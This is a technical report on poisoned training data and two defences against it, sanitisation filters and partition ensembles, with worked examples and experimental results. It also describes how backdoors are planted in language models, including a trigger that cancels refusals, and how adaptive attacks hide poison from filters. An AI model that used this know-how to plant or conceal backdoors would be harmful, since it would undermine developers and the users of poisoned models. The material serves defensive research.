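# Data sanitisation and robust training ensembles as defences against poisoned training data

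## Poisoned training data and the two defences

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, alters or removes some of a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), date the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots.

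A developer who has to train on outside data can defend against poisoning in two broad ways. Data sanitisation means finding suspect examples and removing them before training starts. A partition ensemble keeps the suspect examples but limits their influence. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes the models' majority vote as the prediction. A poisoned example then influences only one model, which has one vote among many.

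### How poison gets into training data

Collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive, so many organisations get it from elsewhere. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes three situations that make poisoning possible. A developer may train a model from scratch on outside data, fine-tune an existing model (train it further for a particular task) on outside data, or hand the whole training job to a third party. Sanitisation and ensembles help only a developer who runs the training, because a dishonest contractor could put back the data the customer had removed and ignore any instruction to split the data.

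Language models are the most exposed to poisoning, because their developers gather text from all over the public web. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Later stages of training also rely on outsiders, since developers often pay large numbers of people to write or rate answers. Members of one protest movement publish corrupted material in the hope that AI companies will collect it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who use a tool called Nightshade to make their pictures harder for a model to learn from, through changes that people hardly notice. According to the article, companies filter and review their data, which makes a commercial model a hard target.

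Few attacks on working systems have been documented. One case involves Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports about which messages are spam. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) how advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of their own spam as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Vassilev and colleagues give a different account, in which attackers sent millions of emails at about the time of a 2016 incident with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be offensive. Bursztein's account is first-hand and more specific, so it is probably more reliable. He gives no figure for any damage to the filter.

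The Gmail attackers depended on being able to supply a great many labels. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples any one user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with its predecessor, and testing it on a curated set of known attacks and normal messages before launch. The contribution limit reduces the amount of poisoned data that arrives, before either sanitisation or voting is applied.

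### What attackers aim for

An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on most inputs until the model is no longer worth using. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated one in 2008 against SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. They made the filter useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages. Their poison was spam stuffed with words common in legitimate email, which led the filter to block legitimate messages.

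A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. Nelson and colleagues also showed an early version of this, in which the filter stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or an image patch. BadNets, the first published example, added a small patch to some training images in 2017 and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Unlike the other attacks, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once to poison the training data and again to put the trigger in an input.

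These aims affect how easily a defender can detect an attack. An availability attack shows up in ordinary accuracy tests, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, although a developer would rather stop it before training. Targeted attacks and backdoors can leave accuracy on ordinary test data almost unchanged, so a developer who tests only for accuracy may release the model without noticing the attack.

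Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker chooses the content of an example while someone else labels it, and the label is usually correct. An incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and runs antivirus tools on them, fits this pattern because the submitter supplied the files and the tools supplied the labels. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, someone used an automated tool to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. Some of the variants could not run, but the antivirus tools still classified them as the original ransomware family. Clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but they need less access, and a reviewer who checks labels against examples will find nothing wrong.

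### How much poison an attack needs

The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker can change. Researchers have usually stated it as a share, such as the 1% of messages in the SpamBayes experiment. A share can be misleading for language models because larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage soon becomes more than any attacker could plausibly plant.

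Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. Including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured the model's output by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

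The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

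Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues used this measure in a second experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and counted the percentage of triggered outputs in which the language changed. They also checked that the model stayed in English when there was no trigger, or only a similar-looking one, because a backdoor that activates at random is easy to notice. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same held when they fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests and planted a trigger that cancelled the refusal. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly and at uneven rates.

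The figure of 250 may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the researchers chose simple behaviours partly because they are easy to measure. The finding that adding clean data did not protect the models is more likely to hold.

### How NIST classifies the defences

The NIST report, AI 100-2e2025, catalogues attacks on AI systems and the known ways to mitigate them. Its authors come from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, the UK AI Security Institute, Northeastern University and Cisco, and they based it on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. A survey by Cinà and colleagues inspired the report's classification of poisoning attacks.

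NIST published the first version of the report by Vassilev and colleagues in January 2024 and the final version in March 2025. Its guidelines for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems are voluntary, and following them is not a legal defence. NIST planned to update the report every year, but on 13 November 2026 its web page still showed the March 2025 edition as final.

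Vassilev and colleagues define training data sanitisation and robust training in their report's list of mitigations for availability attacks. Sanitisation techniques "clean the training set and remove the poisoned samples" before training. Robust training changes the training algorithm itself so that the resulting model is more robust. Their first example of robust training is to train several models and let them vote.

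Partition ensembles appear again a few pages later among the mitigations for backdoors, under the heading "certified defenses", meaning defences with a mathematical guarantee. The entry names Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains one model on each separate part of the data, and cites a paper that was also cited earlier for model voting. The report therefore has two names for one technique, and a reader who looks up only one type of attack will find only half of the material on it.

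| Type of attack | Sanitisation | Voting ensembles | Other defences in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Yes, including outlier detection and label cleaning | Yes, as "model voting" under robust training | Trimmed loss, randomised smoothing |
| Targeted | Yes, together with data validation | No entry | Access controls, records of where data came from, differential privacy |
| Backdoor | Yes, including outlier detection and clustering | Yes, as partition ensembles under certified defences | Reconstructing the trigger, inspecting and repairing the model |

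The gap for targeted attacks is odd, because a partition ensemble's guarantee applies to individual predictions, which a targeted attack tries to change.

The two defences also overlap. One of the earliest sanitisation methods trained several models on subsets of the data and used their majority vote to decide which examples to discard. In this report, "voting ensemble" refers only to models that vote on the final prediction.

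Three other methods are related to voting. A trimmed loss function excludes from training the examples that the model fits worst, assuming that poisoned examples are likely to be among them. Randomised smoothing adds random noise during training so that a few flipped labels have little effect on the result. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence the trained model, but usually reduces accuracy. It began as a privacy technique, and the report lists it for only one of the three types of attack in the table, targeted attacks.

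### What each defence depends on

Sanitisation protects a model only if several conditions hold together.

- **Poisoned examples differ from clean ones.** Vassilev and colleagues say that they typically do. But an attacker has every reason to make them similar, above all in an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it will meet.
- **The defender can find the difference in data that is already contaminated.** Most filters need some picture of what normal data looks like. Unless the developer has a trusted clean sample, that picture has to come from the same dataset that contains the poison.
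- **Removal costs little.** The measure of the cost is the false positive rate, the share of clean examples that a filter wrongly removes. Small rates add up when poison is rare. In the largest training run by Souly and colleagues, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have thrown away about 260 million tokens of clean text to catch at most 420,000 tokens of poison, or roughly 600 to 1.
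- **Whatever the filter misses is harmless.** The share of poisoned examples that a filter removes is its recall. A recall of 90% sounds good, but an attacker who planted 2,500 documents would still have 250 in the training set, and 250 were enough in those experiments.

Ensembles avoid the problem of recognising poison, and depend on other things.

- **Each example reaches only a few models.** Splitting the data takes care of this as long as the models have nothing else in common. If they all start from one pretrained model and someone has poisoned that, every vote is suspect.
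- **Each model is accurate on its share of the data.** More parts mean more votes, but also fewer examples for each model to learn from. Where a task needs a lot of data, the individual models may become too weak for their majority to be worth much.
- **The vote margin exceeds what the attacker can overturn.** The vote margin is the gap in votes between the winning answer and the runner-up. If it is wide enough, the defender can issue a certificate, a proof that one prediction stays the same for every attack within a stated poison budget. The share of test inputs that the ensemble both answers correctly and certifies at that budget is its certified accuracy.

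The last condition makes the size of the attacker's budget as much a problem for ensembles as for filters. If each poisoned example can corrupt one model, 250 examples can corrupt 250 models, however large the dataset is. An ensemble of 100 models could not certify a prediction against that many poisoned examples, even if all 100 models agreed.

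## How data sanitisation picks out suspect examples

Some sanitisation filters check how other models classify a training example, or how the example affects accuracy. Others compare it with examples that have the same label, using either the raw data or a trained network's internal representations. The filters described here were published between 2008 and 2021, and most of their tests used attacks that were not designed to evade the filter. The high detection rates below therefore give little idea of how a filter would do against an adaptive attack.

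### Models that vote on the training data

In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues worked on anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alert at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. Their method relies on the fact that a particular attack usually lasts only a short while, so most of a long recording should be free of it.

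1. Cut the recording into slices of a few hours and train a small detector, a "micro-model", on each slice.
2. Run each packet of training traffic past all the micro-models. Each one labels the packet 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal.
3. Average the labels, either equally or with more weight for micro-models that trained on more packets.
4. Drop the packet if the average is above a threshold V, and train one final detector on the packets that remain.

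With 100 equally weighted micro-models and V at 0.45, the filter drops any packet that at least 46 of them label abnormal. It would still drop an attack that had contaminated 54 slices if the other 46 micro-models all recognised it as abnormal, but an attack in 55 slices would get through.

Cretu and colleagues used 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts, about four million packets. They built micro-models from the first 300 hours, cleaned the next 100 and tested on the last 100. A detector called Anagram missed every attack packet when trained on uncleaned traffic and caught every one when trained on cleaned traffic. Its false alarm rate rose, but never above 0.34%. A second detector, Payl, caught between 61% and 87% after cleaning, depending on the host. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best detection and the attacks were of only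 a few kinds, all aimed at one brand of forum software.

The method needs a long recording, and it fails if the attack continues throughout that recording. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They suggested that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, since it would be hard for an attacker to contaminate many sites at once.

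Unlike the models in a partition ensemble, the micro-models vote only on which training data to keep, and then a single detector makes all the predictions. If a poisoned packet passes the vote, nothing afterwards limits its influence on that detector.

### Testing what an example does to accuracy

A more direct approach is to train with and without an example and see what changes. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), proposed this as a defence against their own attack on SpamBayes and called it Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each email under test, they drew 20 messages at random for training and another 50 for validation. They trained the filter on the 20 messages with and without the email, and counted the change in errors on the 50. They repeated this with five random draws and rejected the email if it added enough errors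 on average.

One test of RONI used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 examples of each of seven variants of the attack that fills spam with common words. RONI caught every attack email and flagged none of the ordinary spam. On average, each attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more of the legitimate validation messages, while the most harmful ordinary spam message made it misjudge 4.4 more, so any cut-off between those two numbers would have separated the groups.

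The tiny training sets help explain this clean result. One email among 20 has far more influence than one among 10,000, so its effect is easy to see. But the 20 messages come from the same pool that the attacker may have poisoned. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, about 18% of the random training sets already contain at least one poisoned email, and adding another may then make less difference. Nelson and colleagues called their experiments preliminary and planned larger ones.

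RONI suits availability attacks, which do visible damage to ordinary accuracy. It failed on the same researchers' targeted attack because that attack harmed only the handling of one future email, which was not in the validation set. Backdoors cause a similar problem. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the defender cannot measure the damage because they have no inputs containing the trigger. The researchers also consider this kind of defence infeasible for deep neural networks because it needs so much retraining. Even for a spam filter, RONI needs at least five extra training runs per email.

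### Removing examples that lie far from their class

Distance filters need much less computation because they require no extra training runs. They treat each example as a point in space, find the centre of each class (the average of its points), and remove points that are too far from the centre of their class.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two such filters for binary classification. Here x is an example, μ is the centre of its labelled class, and μ′ is the centre of the other class.

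- **The sphere filter** keeps the example if ‖x − μ‖ ≤ r, meaning that it lies within a chosen radius r of its own centre.
- **The slab filter** keeps it if |(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s. This measures distance only along the line between the two centres, which is the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

These filters suit availability attacks that use extreme examples to distort a simple classifier. Steinhardt and colleagues tested them against an attacker who knew the filter and all the clean data. The classifier had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The clean training set had 13,007 images, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 30% of that number.

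In one version, the filters used the true class centres, which a real defender would not know. No attack raised the classifier's error above 4%, and the researchers calculated that no attack could raise it above roughly 7%. In a second version, the filters computed the centres from the poisoned data, and the error rose from 1% to 40%. On a set of dog and fish photographs, it rose from 1% to 22%.

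The attacker had concentrated most of the poison at one spot, which pulled the class centre towards it. That also turned the line along which the slab filter measured distance, so points that would have failed the test with the true centres now passed. This is the clearest evidence that a filter can fail simply because it learned what is normal from contaminated data. The filters still worked when the poison was no more than 5%.

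A defender could compute the centres from a trusted sample instead. But *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that such a sample may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough trusted data could train on that alone.

### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, looks for poisoned examples inside the trained network, because distance in the raw data is a poor guide to backdoors when a small patch changes only a few pixels. A backdoored network gives a clean image of a speed limit sign and a poisoned image of a stop sign the same label, but it detects the features of a speed limit sign in the first and the features of a stop sign plus a trigger in the second. The method looks for that difference in the network's activations.

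1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations (the numerical outputs) of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each set of activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each example with the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
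5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the last step is to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The simplest is to compare the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half while a small share of poison formed a small cluster. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The third takes the most computation and involves training a new network without one cluster, then seeing how it classifies the examples left out. If it mostly gives them some other label, they are probably poison.

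The retraining test takes the most computation but worked best, giving the right answer for every class tested. The relative sizes of the two groups did not distinguish a clean class of digits, which split 30/70, from a class of traffic signs with 30% poison, which split 29/71. The silhouette score for those signs was 0.09 both with and without poison.

With 10% poison in each class of a handwritten digit dataset, the clustering separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when the researchers tried to make the separation harder by merging several digits into one class and by drawing the poison from several classes.

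These are large amounts of poison. On the traffic signs, the researchers could not plant the backdoor with 10% or less. Subtler triggers are harder to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel, which leaves poisoned and clean examples poorly separated. The method also works better on backdoors with false labels than on clean-label ones, because it relies on poisoned examples resembling the class they really came from.

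The defender has to train one full network to find the poisoned examples, plus another for each cluster that needs the retraining test. Repairing the poisoned network can take less training than starting again. Chen and colleagues corrected the poisoned digits' labels and continued training for 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset when they retrained from scratch.

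### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also used a trained network's internal representation of each example, but scored the examples individually instead of clustering them. The method assumes that a group of poisoned examples stretches its class's representations in one direction, so it treats the examples furthest out in that direction as the most suspicious.

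Take one class with n examples, and let rᵢ be the list of numbers by which the network represents example i.

1. Compute the average representation, r̄, and subtract it from each rᵢ. This centres the class on zero.
2. Stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix M and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the examples are most spread out. It makes the sum of the squared projections as large as possible.
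3. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes, and retrain from scratch.

Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples they expect in a class. The defender therefore has to guess that maximum, and the extra removals include some clean examples.

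Suppose a class has four clean points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one poisoned point at (0, 5). The clean points average (0, 0), but the poisoned point moves the average to (0, 1).

| Point | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −2) | 4 |
| (0, 5), poisoned | (0, 4) | 16 |

The squared horizontal positions add up to 2 and the squared vertical positions to 22. The products of the two positions sum to zero, so v points straight up and the score is the squared vertical position. The poisoned point has the highest score by far. It has also distorted the clean points' scores by pulling the average upwards. The clean point (0, −1) gets 4 only because of this shift, and a filter that removed two points would remove it too.

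The method works here because of how a mixture of two groups spreads out. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the gap between the poisoned and clean averages, and Σ the covariance (a matrix that records the spread in every direction). Then

Σ(all) = (1 − ε) Σ(clean) + ε Σ(poison) + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance along the line between the clean and poisoned averages. In the example, ε is 0.2 and the averages are 5 apart, so the term adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 to the vertical variance, raising it from 0.4 to 4.4.

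Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups, apart from a small fraction of each, if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, σ² is 0.5, so the condition requires a squared gap of at least 15, and the actual value is 25. The method can also work when the gap is smaller, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary. The division by ε matters more, because it means that rarer poison has to lie further away to meet the condition. At 5% poison the condition requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations, and at 1% about 24. Attacks can work at such low shares. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% poison.

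The original experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images to one class, each with a small mark and a false label. Before filtering, the attack success rate was between 74% and almost 100%. In 9 of the 16 main runs, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% measured for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%.

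The filter kept working when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase the natural variation. It did not work on raw pixels, so the defender has to train one network before filtering and another afterwards. Like Activation Clustering, it suits backdoors, which a network has to represent strongly to learn. It does much worse when the representations of poisoned and clean examples overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the filter found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes in an attack designed to produce that overlap.

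### Correcting for contaminated statistics

Spectral Signatures assumes that poison causes the largest spread in its class, so it can fail when clean data varies more in another direction. If the two clean points on the horizontal axis were moved out to (6, 0) and (−6, 0), with the other points unchanged, the squared horizontal positions would add up to 72 and the vertical ones still to 22, so v would be horizontal. The two outer clean points would score 36 each and the poisoned point 0, so the filter would remove clean data and keep the poison.

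Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happens often with real images. The usual remedy for uneven variation is whitening, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. But whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean data, and the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The table shows the squared distance of the five points from the centre after whitening with the clean data's mean and covariance, and after whitening with the mixture's.

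| Point | Spectral Signatures score | Whitened with statistics of all points | Whitened with statistics of clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 36 | 2.7 | 2 |
| (−6, 0) | 36 | 2.7 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| (0, 5), poisoned | 0 | 3.6 | 50 |

The poisoned point is obvious after whitening with the clean statistics but barely stands out after whitening with the contaminated ones, because the point itself has increased the vertical variance, which whitening then shrinks.

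Robust estimation is used to try to recover the clean data's statistics from a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. An ordinary average offers no protection against poisoning. If four clean points average (0, 0) and a poisoned point is at (0, 500), the average of all five is (0, 100). *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a simple robust method for estimating the mean, which finds the direction of greatest spread, discards points unusually far along it, and repeats until the largest spread is small.

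SPECTRE uses a more elaborate estimator for the mean and covariance. If the clean data follow a normal distribution and there are enough examples, the estimation error depends on the share of poison, not on how far it lies from the clean data. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class, each represented by 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore first compresses the representations, choosing the number of dimensions automatically. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data, whitens the data, scores the examples, removes the most suspicious and retrains the model.

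To score examples, Hayase and colleagues adapted the quantum entropy score from the 2019 paper. It is a compromise between an example's total distance from the centre and its distance along the top direction alone. In one test with 500 poisoned images, the top direction alone missed 118, total distance missed 3, and the quantum entropy score missed none.

They tested the full method on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of backdoor, and repeated the tests with ordinary whitening and with no whitening. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

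| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel, 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel, 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two wave patterns, 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Corner marks with correct labels, 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening was sometimes enough, but only robust whitening worked throughout. It kept the attack success rate after retraining below 1% in every pixel and wave-pattern test. Spectral Signatures did well against 500 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger. It left the rate at 88% when there were 250, far worse than Tran and colleagues had found with that number, so the result evidently depends on the trigger and the classes involved. With 125, it raised the rate from 63% to 83% because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. A simplified form of Activation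 Clustering left the rate at 82% or more in all three one-pixel tests.

Hayase and colleagues chose how many images to remove based on the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know, although they report that the exact setting made little difference. They did not test an attack designed to evade SPECTRE. The method also has to identify which class the attacker poisoned, and it did so correctly in every test where the attack success rate was above 33%.

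Both Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE sort examples by label before looking for poison, but the web text used to train language models has no such labels. Very large datasets are also a problem, because adding clean data lowers the poison's share, which weakens the trace that Spectral Signatures detects. Adding clean data did not weaken the attacks by Souly and colleagues. At the 0.00016% share in their largest model, the condition that Tran and colleagues proved would require a gap of more than 1,900 standard deviations. Whitening can reduce the natural variation that hides the poison, but the smallest share in the SPECTRE tests was still thousands of times larger than 0.00016%.

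## Whether poisoned examples must differ from clean ones

Most of the filters described so far did well against attackers who did not try to evade them. A more determined attacker may be able to make poisoned examples that look normal. In some cases, nothing in the data may distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, and then no filter can separate them.

A filter can still be useful if some poisoned examples look normal, as long as those that pass it cannot do much harm. The best theoretical case for sanitisation depends on this weaker condition.

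### Limiting the damage that can pass a filter

Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how much harm an attacker can do with examples that an outlier filter would accept. Suppose there are n clean examples, the attacker adds εn poisoned ones, and the filter accepts only examples inside some region F. A model's loss on an example is a number that measures how badly the model does on it, with zero as the best score. For any model θ, let

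U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example in F)

The loss of the trained model on the clean data cannot exceed U(θ), for these reasons:

1. All the poison that passes the filter lies in F. The total loss of θ on the clean and poisoned data together, divided by n, is therefore at most U(θ).
2. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on that combined data, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of θ.
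3. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean part is no higher than its loss on everything.

This holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that gives the lowest limit. If some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on every example in F, then 30% poison cannot raise the trained model's loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

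At 30% poison, the limit was below 0.1 on both image datasets that Steinhardt and colleagues tested, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish. This meant a classification error of at most 7% on the digits and 10% on the dogs and fish. The search for θ also produces an attack, which came close to the limit on these datasets, so the limit could not have been much lower.

The calculation assumes that the dataset is large enough for loss on the training data to resemble loss on new data, and that the filter does not discard clean examples the model needs. It also works only for models whose training reliably finds the lowest loss, so it does not cover neural networks. The limits of 7% and 10% apply to a filter that already knows the true class centres, and the defender needs clean data to calculate these limits. The researchers therefore recommend the method for comparing filters at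 the design stage, not as a guarantee for a working system.

Even with a filter that uses the true centres, an attacker can do a lot of harm. On 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, the attack raised the classifier's error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison. The classifier's input recorded which of 89,527 words each review contained. Most of those words reveal little about whether the reviewer liked the film, and the average positive review is close to the average negative one. An attacker can therefore change a review a great deal without leaving F. Whether harmful poison has to stand out depends on the dataset, and text seems to be harder to protect than simple images.

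### Attacks designed to pass the filters

The same three researchers later tested filters that have to learn what is normal from contaminated data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, they attacked a linear classifier protected by five kinds of filter. The sphere and slab filters are based on class centres. The other three use an example's distance from its nearest neighbours, how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example, and its distance from the data's main directions of variation.

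Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. None of the older attacks the researchers tried could get past the filters, so a developer who had tested a filter only against those attacks would have thought it worked.

The new attacks succeeded partly because the poisoned examples were close to each other. A filter that removes points far from their five nearest neighbours will keep a poisoned point if those neighbours are also poisoned and close by. Filters based on class centres are harder to fool in this way, because 3% poison does not move a centre very far. The researchers attacked those filters by searching for the most harmful points within the cut-off.

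They also found that poisoned examples need not have a high loss, because a model trained on them can learn to fit them well. Regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits individual examples, sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable. A strongly regularised model cannot fit a few poisoned points as exceptions, so they may change its predictions on clean examples.

These attackers had unusual advantages. They knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and no person looked at the examples. A human reader might well have noticed that some of the poisoned emails and reviews made no sense. But when a dataset is too large to read, an automatic filter may be the only check.

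### Hiding poison in a network's representations

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE depend on a trained network representing poisoned and clean examples differently. Attackers who control the training process can prevent this. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that attackers who only supply data can sometimes prevent it too, despite having less influence.

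In an ordinary backdoor attack, every image with the trigger has the attacker's chosen label. The network can classify these images by the trigger alone, so it represents them very differently from clean ones. Qi and colleagues also added images that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. The network then had to use the rest of the image too, and its representations of poisoned and clean images became more alike. Varying the trigger from image to image made the poisoned images less likely to form a single cluster.

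They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 150 falsely labelled images. The table compares an ordinary small-patch backdoor with an adaptive version. SCAn is another filter that looks for clusters in a network's representations.

| Filter | Ordinary attack: poison removed | Ordinary attack: clean data removed | Adaptive attack: poison removed | Adaptive attack: clean data removed | Adaptive attack success rate after filtering |
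|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.5% | 94.8% |

The adaptive attack's success rate was 97.5% with no filter, so filtering made almost no difference. A second adaptive attack, which blended a faint picture into the whole image, gave similar results, and the filters removed between 0% and 13.3% of its poison. SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poison from each of six older attacks.

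This concealment lowered the blended attack's success rate without any filter from 89% to 76.5%. Concealment also became much harder with 1,000 poisoned images, because the network then learned the trigger strongly anyway. When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary between poisoned and clean images, they still found some difference between the two groups. A better filter might find that difference, so these experiments do not prove that detection is impossible.

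Poison is also easier to hide when the clean data varies widely. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied classifiers that learn to recognise malicious software. Security companies often train them on files from public feeds similar to VirusTotal, which makes a clean-label backdoor possible. An attacker can submit harmless programs that contain a hidden pattern, then put the same pattern into malware so that the classifier treats it as harmless.

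The attack worked on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. Severi and colleagues used only feature values found in real harmless software, and they found the poison difficult to detect because such software is diverse. It includes programs written for a single company, many versions of popular products, and the output of different compilers. A strict outlier filter would remove much of this variety, which a classifier needs in its training data to avoid false alarms.

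### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

A better filter would not help if the poisoned dataset could equally well be a clean one. Suppose a collection includes 10,000 photographs of dogs, 500 of them on red leads. The dogs' owners may have taken and uploaded all 500 with no bad intentions. Or an attacker may have uploaded the same 500, correctly labelled, so that a classifier would associate red leads with dogs. The attacker could then put a red lead on a cat and have the classifier label it "dog".

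The files are the same in both cases, so a filter that examines only the data must treat them the same way. Removing the 500 photographs throws out good data if there was no attack, and keeping them leaves in all the poison if there was one. The classifier also learns the same weakness even if the photographs were collected honestly. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would need other information, such as a record of who uploaded each photograph.

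In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument with real datasets. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a photograph of something else. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger. Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

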